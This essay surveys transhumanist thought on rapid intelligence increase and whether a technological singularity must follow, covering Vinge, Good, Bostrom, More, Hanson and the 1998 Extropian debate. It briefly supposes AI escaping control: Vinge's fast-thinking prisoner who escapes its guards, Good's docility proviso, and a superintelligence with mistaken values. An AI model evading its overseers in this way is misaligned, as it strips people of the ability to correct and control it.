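# Rapid intelligence increase without a technological singularity in transhumanist thought

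## Transhumanism and the idea of a technological singularity

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the present human limits of mind, body and lifespan. A technological singularity is a break in history caused by technology, usually through superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Writers differ on whether the break must also be sudden or unpredictable. The two ideas have shared many advocates since the 1990s, but transhumanism is a view about what people should do, while the singularity is a forecast. Many transhumanists expect human or machine intelligence to rise fast but doubt that a singularity will follow.

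### The transhumanist movement

The biologist Julian Huxley, the first director-general of UNESCO, proposed the word "transhumanism" in 1957 as the name for a new belief. In the essay *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted in 2015), he described that belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself". He proposed to achieve this through education, a better social environment and techniques of spiritual development. He thought that most people develop only a small fraction of their mental capacity, and he wanted upbringing to develop children's native intelligence instead of frustrating it. Machines play no part in the essay. Huxley expected human life eventually to become as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an extinct early human, but he described no sudden break leading to it.

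The philosopher Max More gave the word "transhumanism" its current meaning in 1990. He recounts in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that Huxley's use came to light only years after the new movement had coined the term for itself. More defined transhumanism as a family of outlooks on life whose adherents want to use science and technology to continue and speed up the evolution of intelligence beyond its present human form. Acceleration was therefore part of the idea from the start, though the definition sets no rate.

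Max More and Tom W. Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, naming it after their metaphorical opposite of entropy. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom dates the founding of the Extropy Institute to 1992 and recalls that many people first encountered transhumanist views on its mailing list. The economist Robin Hanson and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, were regulars in these circles. Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make the movement more academically respectable. The association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries by 2005 and later took the name Humanity+.

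The association's reference text, *The Transhumanist FAQ* (Bostrom, 2003), is a long set of questions and answers that Bostrom wrote with help from dozens of contributors. It defines transhumanism as a movement whose members believe it is possible and desirable to fundamentally improve the human condition through applied reason. The technologies Bostrom has in mind would eliminate ageing and greatly enhance people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. He also uses the word for the study of such technologies' potential benefits and dangers.

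The terms "posthuman" and "upload" come from the same text. A posthuman is a possible future being whose basic capacities so far exceed those of present humans that we would no longer clearly call it human. The term does not imply that ordinary humans have died out. A posthuman could be a wholly artificial mind, an upload (a human mind transferred to a computer and then enhanced), or a biological person after many small improvements that add up to a profound change. The last route is relevant here because it allows someone to become posthuman without any single dramatic event.

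Superintelligence can be weak or strong. Weak superintelligence is a human-like intellect that runs faster. For example, an uploaded mind running at a thousand times the speed of a brain would think a thousand times as many thoughts in a day. Strong superintelligence is also better in kind. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a dog's brain, which would not amount to a human intellect however much it was sped up. He concedes that the line may blur, since a person who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle compute anything that a computer can.

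### Intelligence increase as an older aim

People wanted to raise human intelligence long before transhumanists spoke of a singularity. Bostrom traces the wish to the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane, who predicted in *Daedalus* (1923) that genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter. Six years later, J. D. Bernal speculated that advanced social science and psychology could improve the mind. Both aimed for a better human stock or a better-organised society, which would take generations.

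Timothy Leary, the psychologist who had promoted LSD in the 1960s, turned the aim into the slogan SMI²LE, which stands for Space Migration, Intelligence Increase, Life Extension. According to the online magazine The Outline, it was first published in his book *Terra II* (1974). *Neuropolitics* (Leary, Wilson and Koopman, 1977) lists the three phrases at the front of the book as "The Tactics of Evolution". Leary campaigned for the programme after his release from prison in 1976. McCray (2013), in *Timothy Leary SMI²LEs at Carl Sagan*, shows that he borrowed much of it from the space-colony plans of the physicist Gerard O'Neill, who deliberately kept his distance from Leary.

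Leary expected the gain in intelligence to come quickly. In *Space Migration*, he told his readers that they would all witness "an incredible acceleration in human intelligence", if not in their own nervous systems then in those of most other people. In the same passage, he wrongly predicted that more than half of those readers would live, work or holiday in orbit within a decade or two.

The causes Leary and his circle named are more informative than the dates. At Harvard, Leary had worked on the hypothesis that the right chemical could free the brain from fixed habits and let it form new ones. Daniel Gilbertson, who introduced *Neuropolitics*, thought that new, open habitats in space would stimulate intelligence, by which he did not mean IQ. A drug or a new environment can raise ability a good deal, but neither creates a loop in which a smarter mind produces a still smarter one.

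In *Human Intelligence Increase*, Robert Anton Wilson (1980), Leary's co-author, forecast more change in human life over the next 40 years than over the previous 4,000, an average pace more than a hundred times as high. He called this "a perfectly safe, non-Utopian prediction" and attributed the change to forces that had been at work for millennia, including the intensification of intelligence. His transhumanist forecast, made thirteen years before the best-known essay on the singularity, presented very rapid change as the continuation of an old process.

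### From von Neumann to Vinge

The idea of a technological singularity has a separate origin, in a conversation between the mathematician John von Neumann and his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann* (1958), a tribute written after von Neumann's death in February 1957, Ulam recalled that they had discussed the ever faster progress of technology and changes in the way people live. Ulam wrote that this acceleration seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form.

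Later authors have relied heavily on that sentence, although it is a second-hand report. Ulam (1957) told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, in a letter about the first draft, that he had written the piece in haste to meet a deadline. Later authors have also read more into the remark than it contains. For example, More cites it as an early statement of the idea that machine superintelligence will drive technological progress, but Ulam's sentence doesn't mention thinking machines. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge noticed this and thought von Neumann meant normal progress, which fits the words better.

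In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, his name for a runaway rise in machine intelligence that leaves human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

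Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine makes it a better designer than any human, so it is easy to infer that it could design one improved successor. An intelligence explosion also requires each successor to produce another, without the gains shrinking or taking ever longer to achieve. The passage in which Good states the argument gives no figure for the size of each improvement or the time it would take. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

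Vinge brought these strands together under one name. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, a paper he first gave at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, argued that technology was about to create entities with greater than human intelligence. He saw four routes to them:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent;
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users;
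- interfaces so intimate that people who work through them count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect itself.

The first three depend on computer hardware, and its steady improvement led Vinge to expect the event within thirty years. To be more specific, he added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but the 2030 limit has not yet passed.

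Vinge argued that superhuman intelligence would lead to a singularity because of its effect on the pace of progress. He compared the change to the earlier step from animals to humans. Animals adapt to problems and sometimes invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans can model the world in their heads and ask "what if", so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open a similar gap between themselves and humans, and they could create still more intelligent minds in even less time. Vinge expected this progress to run away, perhaps "in the blink of an eye", and to lead to a world that people today can hardly picture.

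In the essay, Vinge used the term "intelligence amplification" for raising people's abilities, through biology or close work with machines, instead of building separate artificial minds. He thought this was probably a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure artificial intelligence, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human case. He remarked that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. Vinge thought enhanced humans could also set off the singularity, so a transhumanist who expects them instead of superhuman machines has not yet given a reason to doubt it.

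Vinge also considered what would happen without a singularity. He suggested that the brain might be a far more powerful computer than most researchers believed, or that machines might be unable to think at all. In that case, he wrote, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work, no machine would ever wake up, and people would enjoy a golden age that was also an end of progress. Vinge thus considered two outcomes, a runaway and a plateau. Transhumanists who doubt the singularity envision a third, in which intelligence keeps rising well past the human level without a runaway.

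### Neither idea implies the other

Bostrom observed in 2005 that transhumanists held "diverging views about the singularity". Some saw it as likely, while others thought progress in artificial intelligence would probably never lead to very sudden and dramatic change. He called neither group unorthodox, because on his account transhumanism does not depend on superintelligence, uploading or any other radical technology. Drugs that improve memory, genetic screening of embryos, prosthetics and closer links between people and computers already existed or were a few decades away, and he thought they could together transform the human condition profoundly.

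More agrees that no specific prediction is essential to transhumanism, which in his view sets goals but not a timetable. Among those who foresee a singularity, he writes, some expect a one-time jump when superintelligence arrives, while others expect continuous acceleration driven by exponential trends in computing. Those who doubt that there will be a singularity expect technology to advance at different rates in different sectors, with faster and slower periods depending on economic and social conditions. More's own term for a historically fast but continuous passage to a posthuman condition is "surge". Since some people call even a smooth rise a singularity, smoothness alone does not distinguish a rapid increase in intelligence from a singularity.

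Expecting a singularity also does not commit a person to transhumanism. Vinge believed that a singularity was coming but had reservations about it. He listed human extinction among the possible results and admitted that he would be more comfortable watching from a thousand years away. If machines brought about a singularity while human minds and bodies stayed the same, the transhumanist programme would remain unfulfilled.

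In the FAQ's entry on the singularity, Bostrom attributes the idea to "some thinkers", who conjecture that technological progress will at some point become so rapid that its curve is nearly vertical. The world might then change almost beyond recognition within months, days or even hours. The most likely cause would be a greater-than-human intelligence that rapidly enhances itself. People often claim both that the change will be abrupt and that nobody can predict what comes after it. Bostrom writes that these claims are logically distinct and that anyone who asserts the second needs a separate argument for it. He notes that transhumanists disagree widely about how probable Vinge's scenario is, although almost all who expect a singularity expect it in this century.

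Humanity+ has kept that entry word for word in version 3.0 of the FAQ, published on its site *What is Transhumanism?*. Other answers in the FAQ show that little of the transhumanist outlook depends on a near-vertical curve of progress. The case for expecting great changes starts from a "conservative projection" that progress will continue as gradually as it has since the seventeenth century. It also includes the figure that, by many measures, science and technology have doubled about every 15 years since the late nineteenth century. At that rate, a century brings between six and seven doublings, or roughly a hundredfold increase, without a break in the trend. The answer on what happens if the project fails is that there is no single project on which everything depends, only many incremental processes that may go faster or more slowly.

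According to the same text, the vast majority of transhumanists expect superintelligence in less than a hundred years. If so, and if they also differ widely over the singularity, many of them must expect superintelligence without being confident of a singularity. Both claims are the impressions of well-placed insiders rather than survey results, so they can't be used to estimate the size of that group.

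Singularitarians, at the opposite pole, want a singularity and work to bring about a safe one. An Extropian known as Mark Plus coined the word in 1991 for anyone who believes in the concept, and it later came to mean an activist. In 2000 the artificial intelligence researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, which describes the singularity as a possible and beneficial secular event that singularitarians work towards. He co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the same year and at first hoped to hasten the event. Within eight months he had begun to worry that high intelligence would not automatically bring benevolence, and he turned to how to make a powerful machine friendly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045, uses a less demanding definition of a singularitarian, as someone who understands the event and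 has reflected on what it means for their own life.

A transhumanist can share the singularitarians' hopes for better minds and longer lives and still think that the singularity they are preparing for will not happen. Anyone who holds this view should explain what a singularity would require beyond a rapid rise in intelligence. The rise might begin slowly, each gain might contribute too little to the next for growth to accelerate out of control, or intelligence might reach an upper limit. The best minds might also improve rapidly while the rest of the world kept changing at its usual pace.

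## What makes a change a singularity

People who disagree about whether a singularity will happen often have different events in mind. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the idea so that it would be examined more closely. Thirteen did, including Bostrom, More, Sandberg and the physicist Michael Nielsen. Vinge replied to them all, and the debate then moved to the Extropians mailing list for two weeks. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later published a version of the exchange in the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*, with eight of the participants as authors.

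### Bostrom's three criteria

Bostrom's comment separated three claims that people tend to run together:

- **Verticality:** technological progress becomes so fast that its curve is nearly vertical.
- **Superintelligence:** technology produces minds far beyond the human level.
- **Unpredictability:** people living before the event cannot know what the world will be like after it.

Bostrom thought Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but found it unclear whether all three were part of Vinge's definition. Suppose progress does become nearly vertical and superintelligence arrives, but the world afterwards turns out to be fairly easy to foresee. One could say that no singularity took place, or that one did and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but one people should settle to avoid talking past one another.

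Who counts as a doubter still depends on how the singularity is defined. Someone who expects superintelligence after a long, steady climb rejects verticality but may accept everything else. That person denies the singularity if the definition includes verticality, but predicts one if superintelligence alone is enough.

In his 1993 essay, Vinge called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and wrote that without it people would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". In 1998 he summed up his position by saying that people might plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for another few years, and that progress would then take forms "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

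Neither point is about speed. Vinge described verticality as "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and he supported it with his analogy to the earlier jump from natural selection to human thought. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, took the analogy to mean that progress speeds up when the processors that do the thinking get faster. He objected that the pace of progress had risen greatly over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although brains ran no faster, and that it hardly changed during the twentieth century, when computers became much faster. Finney (1998), a programmer on the Extropians list, answered that computers might still supply too little of the world's thinking power for the effect to show. That is possible, but it means that Vinge's evidence for verticality was a comparison with a single earlier event.

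Vinge told Finney and the rest of the list that he divided possible futures into three: no recognisable singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, and a soft one is slow, so he counted even a slow passage as a singularity. He had not changed his definition by the time of *The Singularity and Schools*, in which Danaylov (2012) reported that he defined the singularity by superhuman intelligence, whether people build it or acquire it themselves.

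### Nine meanings and three schools

The word went on acquiring meanings after 1998. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine, which fall into four groups.

Four of the meanings of "singularity" concern the pace of progress. "Accelerating change" is exponential or faster growth in technology, along with the economic and social change that accompanies it. Kurzweil is its best-known advocate. "Self-improving technology" is the narrower idea that better tools speed up the development of the next ones. "Infinite progress" means that the rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in a finite time, which few people, if any, find plausible. The "inflexion point" is the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down.

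Two meanings of "singularity" concern minds: Good's intelligence explosion, and the emergence of superintelligence by any route. Another two concern organisation. In a "phase transition", society or life takes a new form, as when single cells combined into multicellular bodies. In a "complexity disaster", increasing interconnection brings growing benefits but makes the system less stable, until a crisis forces it to work differently. The remaining meaning, which Sandberg attributes to Vinge, is the prediction horizon, the date beyond which people today can say nothing useful about the future.

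Sandberg considers the major meanings of "singularity" to be accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence, a grouping he credits to Bostrom. He also asks whether the change is local or global, and whether it happens on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Without these details, the term could describe both a single machine that surpasses everyone in a weekend and a world economy that changes radically over two centuries.

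Because the word "singularity" sounds mathematical, some critics also misunderstand it as a claim that something will become infinite, and they dismiss the whole subject because nothing physical can. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite, and called this implication the greatest weakness of the term. He meant a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description.

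One of the models that Sandberg reviews involves no acceleration. Human intelligence stays fixed at a level X. Machine intelligence starts far below it and grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt, so it passes the human level when t = (X − a)/b. Following a sketch by Yudkowsky, Sandberg adds that people notice differences near the human level much more than differences below it. The apparent intelligence of machines might therefore grow like e^(a + bt), and observers would see a sudden leap. The model makes the large assumption that equal steps on its intelligence scale are meaningful. Still, it shows that superintelligence could take people by surprise without any change in the speed of progress.

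Yudkowsky (2007) divided singularity thinking into three schools and gave each one a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
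| Event Horizon | Minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | The future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, up to the physical limits |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example is someone who extends Moore's law, the steady increase in the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to 2099. This person is trying to guess what superhuman minds will do, which is impossible according to the strong Event Horizon claim. They also assume that progress will keep its present pace after those minds take over the work, contrary to the strong Intelligence Explosion claim.

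A transhumanist can accept all three core claims without accepting any of the strong ones. For example, a feedback loop can amplify improvements without causing a runaway. If each improvement triggers half of another improvement on average, one initial improvement leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 improvements in total, so the feedback doubles the original gain and then stops.

Yudkowsky also objects to defining the singularity as an inflexion point, as an old Extropian FAQ did. He thinks a thesis needs premises and a conclusion, so he asks what makes that point interesting apart from its definition and what would follow from it.

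Almost thirty years after Vinge's 1993 essay, the futurist David Wood gave a much stricter definition in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*. He requires an unprecedented, radical discontinuity in human history, triggered by AIs that are comprehensively more intelligent than humans. The change must take at most a decade once it starts, and its outcome must be practically impossible to foresee. Wood contrasts this with looser uses of the word, such as by Singularity University, a teaching organisation that applies it to disruptions like digital photography replacing film.

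The more conditions a definition has, the easier it is to expect great change and still deny a singularity. Wood requires AI to be the trigger, which would also exclude a break caused by people who had enhanced their own brains, although he later lists brain–computer interfaces and biotechnology among the possible routes. The philosopher Chalmers requires less in *The Singularity*. He defines a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one, and he doesn't require the outcome to be unpredictable.

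### Five hard cases

All these writers would call it a singularity if a machine improved itself to superintelligence within days and left everyone else baffled. They disagree about events that meet only some of the criteria.

| Case | Near-vertical progress? | Superintelligence? | Unpredictable? | Is it a singularity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology without superintelligence | No, though very fast | No | Partly | No |
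| Human-level minds running a thousand times faster | Possibly | Only in a weak sense | Partly | Borderline |
| Superintelligence that arrives over a century | No | Yes | Less so if people are enhanced on the way | Yes for Vinge, no for Wood |
| Kurzweil's 2045 | No | Yes | For unenhanced people | Yes for Kurzweil and Vinge, no if verticality is required |
| A superintelligence that mostly leaves people alone | Possibly, in its own domain | Yes | Not in most human affairs | Yes for Vinge, no for Wood |

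Molecular nanotechnology would let people manufacture almost anything by placing its molecules precisely. Bostrom expected it to bring very fast progress by today's standards, even without superintelligence. But manufacturing would still have to wait for people to design the complex machines and medical instruments, which is a huge task. He thought nanotechnology would take several years to produce most goods, so he saw no singularity in this case. Vinge agreed and went further, predicting that tools and design problems would become so complex that progress as a whole would level off.

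A period with nanotechnology but no superintelligence might not last long. Bostrom thought that nanotechnology would make it easy to build hardware more powerful than a brain. Researchers could then write intelligent software for it or upload human minds, so the singularity would be delayed only if both turned out to be hard. He also thought that superintelligence without nanotechnology might still bring about a singularity. Thought and experience are also important features of the world, and they might change very quickly even though nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer within days.

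A sped-up human-level mind is superintelligent only in the weak sense. Vinge used the example of a fast-thinking dog, before Bostrom did, to show how little speed alone would add. But speed is still useful. Vinge argued that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would eventually find a way to escape. He told the Extropians that sped-up uploads would not become much greater within themselves, but that the outside world would see a form of superhumanity. A sped-up human-level mind is a borderline case under his definition. It would also be easier to predict than a strong superintelligence, because it would still have human motives.

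If the transition to superintelligence took a century, it would be too slow to count as a singularity for Wood, who allows a decade. Vinge would still count it as one, with a soft takeoff, which he hoped for because he thought it would be much safer.

In questions and answers about his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil sets the singularity at 2045 and predicts that the nonbiological intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The singularity is the point at which progress becomes too fast for unenhanced people to follow. He expects smooth exponential trends to lead there, but an exponential curve has no special point. Something that doubles every two years does so in 2045 just as it did in 2025, and the date at which the curve seems to shoot upwards depends on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil's singularity therefore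 depends on the limits of the people observing it. A person who can absorb only a fixed amount of novelty each year will lose track at some date, while someone whose abilities double along with the technology will not.

In "Limited AI", Nielsen doubted that a superintelligence would have to become dominant, which he defined as seizing control of every area in which people think their own dominance matters. The physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and a very intelligent being might likewise lack the wish or the ability to run other people's lives. Humans and bacteria both have some claim to be the dominant species on Earth, because they occupy different niches. If superintelligent machines wanted a niche that people don't use, much of human life would go on as before, and people might even use the machines as they have used the *Penicillium* fungus.

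Vinge found coexistence plausible. Superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, or people might mistake them for forces of nature. He added that "second and third rate superhumans" could still be left in our territory. This worry is reasonable, since a single ambitious system would be enough to end coexistence. Even so, Nielsen's case shows that a superintelligence would have to act on the human world, not just exist, to transform human history.

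The century-long rise and Kurzweil's 2045 scenario matter most for transhumanists who expect intelligence to increase rapidly without a singularity. People reach superintelligence in both cases, so only those who think a singularity requires a sudden break can say that none has occurred. More took this kind of position in the 1998 discussion. He did not doubt that human-level AI would come, but he expected change to be continuous afterwards.

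### The goldfish argument

Unpredictability is harder to assess than verticality, which can be checked against a graph. Transpolitica quotes a 1983 essay in which Vinge wrote of a "stone wall" across any clear view of the future and compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole. He made the claim most strongly in a mid-1990s *Wired* interview, which Kelly (2010) put online in *Singular Visionary*. Vinge said there that he called the event a singularity because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

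Vinge's main argument is an analogy with animals. *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024) recounts a 2008 interview in which he told Orban that a goldfish could not understand what the two men were doing that afternoon. If posthumans are as far above us as we are above goldfish, we cannot understand their world either. Vinge had also noticed the problem as a novelist. Science-fiction writers used to place the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but by 1993 their careful extrapolations put it in the near future. He also gave specific reasons to expect strangeness. For example, posthumans might copy and merge parts of themselves, but our ideas of good and evil assume separate minds that stay the same.

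Yudkowsky states the strong version with a chess example. To know where the computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. By the same reasoning, only a superhuman mind could know what a superhuman mind would do. The argument has a limit, since a weak player who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict that it will win.

Hanson rejected the goldfish analogy's assumption that every creature is baffled by any much cleverer one. He saw one large divide, between minds that can handle abstract ideas and minds that cannot. Theories of language, logic and computation draw a similar line between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and much more restricted ones. A goldfish fails to understand people because it apparently understands nothing abstractly. Humans already have general language, and they have sciences of mind that they can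 apply to minds very different from their own. Groups of people also understand and manage systems too complex for any one member. Another participant, Damien Sullivan, compared the gap between humans and posthumans to the gap between a small computer and a large one. He saw no evidence that minds above ours would differ from us in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch.

Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still felt the strong claim was right, but he had found a view like Hanson's increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. Perhaps the self-aware part of a superhuman would be no deeper than a human mind, but would draw on extraordinarily good intuition. A vast number of unconscious processes would do most of the thinking, as they already do on a smaller scale in people.

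Hanson's argument shows more convincingly that people could understand posthumans than that they could predict them. A student can follow a proof she would never have found, and a voter can understand a new law she did not foresee. If a superintelligence patiently explained itself, we might understand a good deal, but that would not help anyone who had to plan before the superintelligence existed.

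Finney came closer to the problem of prediction by taking the animal analogy literally. Insects don't understand anything in our sense, so Finney asked whether their built-in model of the world works when they deal with people. A butterfly avoids large animals, including humans, and this sometimes saves it from capture. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived around people. People might likewise predict posthumans in a few simple respects that matter to them. This offers limited reassurance, because a butterfly can't use its model to predict that someone is about to build a car park on its meadow.

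### Predicting from limits and from values

Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and pointed out that prediction only requires giving different futures different probabilities. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. Similarly, people can judge some posthuman futures more likely than others and rule some out altogether.

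Physics and mathematics provide the clearest limits on what a superintelligence could do. Sending signals faster than light appears to be impossible at any level of intelligence. In 1982 two groups of researchers showed that quantum mechanics also rules out a device for copying unknown quantum states. They used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people may be able to discover many more limits without any new physics. Nielsen also cited a computing problem called Succinct Circuit Value. Mathematicians have proved that it has no efficient solution on an ordinary computer, so a superintelligence couldn't solve it efficiently on one either.

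Vinge had suggested that a posthuman world might be able to achieve any goal that people could state and objectively measure, and he accepted Nielsen's examples as exceptions. But ruling out some outcomes still leaves many others possible. Nielsen was unsure whether anyone could say much about social, political or economic institutions, which experts struggle to forecast even in our own society.

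Bostrom tried to predict what a superintelligence would do rather than what it couldn't do. He regretted that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition of a singularity, because it creates a mental block. He also noted that if nothing about the world after a singularity can be known, nobody can tell how present actions will affect it, so nobody has any reason to try to bring one about in a good way.

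Bostrom proposed forecasting the outcome from values instead. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence what it wants. Its technology will then allow it to make the world match those wants. The forecaster would therefore ask which values the most influential people are likely to hold when they build it. Each plausible set of values corresponds to a world with as much as possible of what they favour. Bostrom expected history to enter one of these "tracks" and follow it to the end. He also made two predictions that depend less on particular values. A superintelligence would colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing superintelligences would behave in some of the ways economists expect of rational agents.

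The track argument holds only if the builders succeed in giving the machine the values they intend. Bostrom acknowledged that a serious mistake could produce a machine with other aims, such as turning the universe into park benches, and a forecaster would have to predict that mistake too. Even if the machine has the intended values, a forecaster may struggle to work out which arrangement of matter best satisfies them, or to imagine what life in that world would feel like. Bostrom's argument therefore gives conditional forecasts, of the form "if it wants this, expect that". These leave much of the future undescribed, but they are much more than Vinge's wall would allow.

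### A horizon that moves with the observer

Alexander Chislenko, another participant in the 1998 discussion, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon belongs to an observer. Different people reach the limit of their understanding at different points, and the limit moves as they do. He thought most people had already reached theirs, since few had ever tried to understand how the technological system around them was changing. Michael Lorrey, whose message den Otter (1998) quoted on the Extropians list, drew the extreme conclusion that the singularity always lies in the future and nobody will ever reach it.

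The roboticist Hans Moravec had made this objection to Vinge in person in 1982. Vinge told Orban that Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because the transition would seem smooth to anyone who took part in it. "I intend to ride that curve," Moravec said. Vinge conceded that his claims about unintelligibility might be "a moot point" if people became smarter along the way. His own wording often allowed for this, as when he told Blaschke that the later world would be unknowable "to people on our side of the singularity".

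The limit of what people can predict cannot mark a break in history if it recedes as they approach it, and whether it recedes depends on how fast the change is. Over several decades, people could enhance themselves, study each new kind of mind as it appeared and correct their forecasts. They would have no time for this in the most extreme takeoff Vinge described to Orban, which would last about a hundred hours. Even during a slow change, those who stayed unenhanced by choice or through poverty could become unable to follow events. Unpredictability therefore depends partly on how steep the rise in intelligence is, and a transhumanist with good reasons to expect a gradual rise also has good reasons to expect a more predictable one.

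These objections don't refute Vinge's milder claim that a world with superhuman minds would be different in kind from earlier ones and harder to understand in advance. Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found little to object to in "qualitatively less understandable". But people could have made the same claim before other great changes. A hunter-gatherer would have found an industrial city hard to foresee, so being less understandable is a matter of degree and can't by itself distinguish a singularity from rapid progress. Vinge also continued to speculate about superhumans, which he called fun and, if the takeoff was soft, "a matter of life and death".

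Once Vinge had softened the claim, Hanson thought the real disagreement was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman minds may appear sometime in the next billion years and change the world beyond our imagination. Vinge expected them within decades and thought the transformation would take only a few years after that. Hanson pressed him to defend this timetable, but Vinge restated his two points, which do not include it. Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", which most of the doubters could accept.

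## Max More's case for a surge instead of a singularity

More accepted much of Vinge's forecast. In his comment for the exchange that Hanson organised in 1998, he wrote that he had no doubt people would eventually build a machine with human-level intelligence, and that he looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself. But he objected to the assumptions that human-level AI would lead quickly and almost automatically to superintelligence, and that superintelligence would then change everything within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

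The second objection, that the world would respond slowly, matters more to his case. If it holds, there will be no sudden break even if superintelligence appears overnight. The first objection alone doesn't rule out a break, because even superintelligence that took a long time to develop could suddenly transform the world, unless the world had adapted to each advance along the way.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

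More granted that once machines matched people overall, faster hardware would easily produce weak superintelligence. But a sped-up human-level mind would still have a limited imagination and struggle with long chains of reasoning. It would also have to run experiments, wait for the results and get help from slower minds. More thought a few such minds would make little difference to the world. He expected "impressively swift improvements" if millions of them worked together on science, technology and better organisations, but no radical discontinuity.

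More doubted that these fast minds would soon design strong superintelligence. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet their cognitive scientists have not managed to raise it. An AI might think much faster than a single researcher, but people can also speed up their work by dividing it among a large community. More believed that progress depended on fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, which faster thinking alone would not supply. The fast minds might also find other pursuits just as interesting.

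The comparison with human scientists is the weaker part of More's argument. Researchers can copy software, edit the copies and keep the ones that work best, which they cannot do with their own brains. Dividing up work helps only when the parts are independent. If every step of a proof depends on the one before, a thousand mathematicians cannot each take a step, but a single mind running a thousand times faster could work through them in order. The comparison does show that human-level ability isn't enough by itself for rapid self-improvement.

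Vinge replied that most people he spoke to had the opposite doubt, finding human-level machines harder to believe in than the step beyond them. He therefore described how progress might fail before machines reached the human level. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to software's effectiveness, so a millionfold improvement would add only six times that amount. Engineers would keep trying to build larger systems, which would keep failing because of their complexity.

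Vinge offered this as a scenario. He would bet on the failure if programmers went on designing systems in a strictly predictable way, but he thought a singularity was more likely if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods for their most powerful systems. Developers now train the leading AI systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, which is closer to the second path. In a message to the Extropians that September, Vinge ranked a very hard takeoff as the most probable future and a failure to manage complexity as the next. He put more gradual routes, such as intelligence amplification, below both. He and More therefore disagreed most about how likely intelligence was to rise gradually to well past the human level.

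More thought that very large gains in intelligence could take years, decades or centuries, not hours or weeks. He accepted that intelligence helps to produce more intelligence, and he expected a superintelligence to find the next step easier than people had found the previous one. He wrote that this growth would be rapid by historical standards but not a discontinuity. However, his time range is wide enough to include both a three-year transition and a three-century one, and many people living through the shorter one would probably call it a singularity.

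### A superintelligence in a slow world

More, who has a background in economics and philosophy, remarked that the idea of an overnight transformation comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist. He argued that to change anything beyond its own thoughts, a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would mostly have to work at the pace of the large organisations that dominate the economy. Physical changes would also take time unless advanced robots and nanotechnology already existed. More called these constraints the "viscosity" of the rest of the world.

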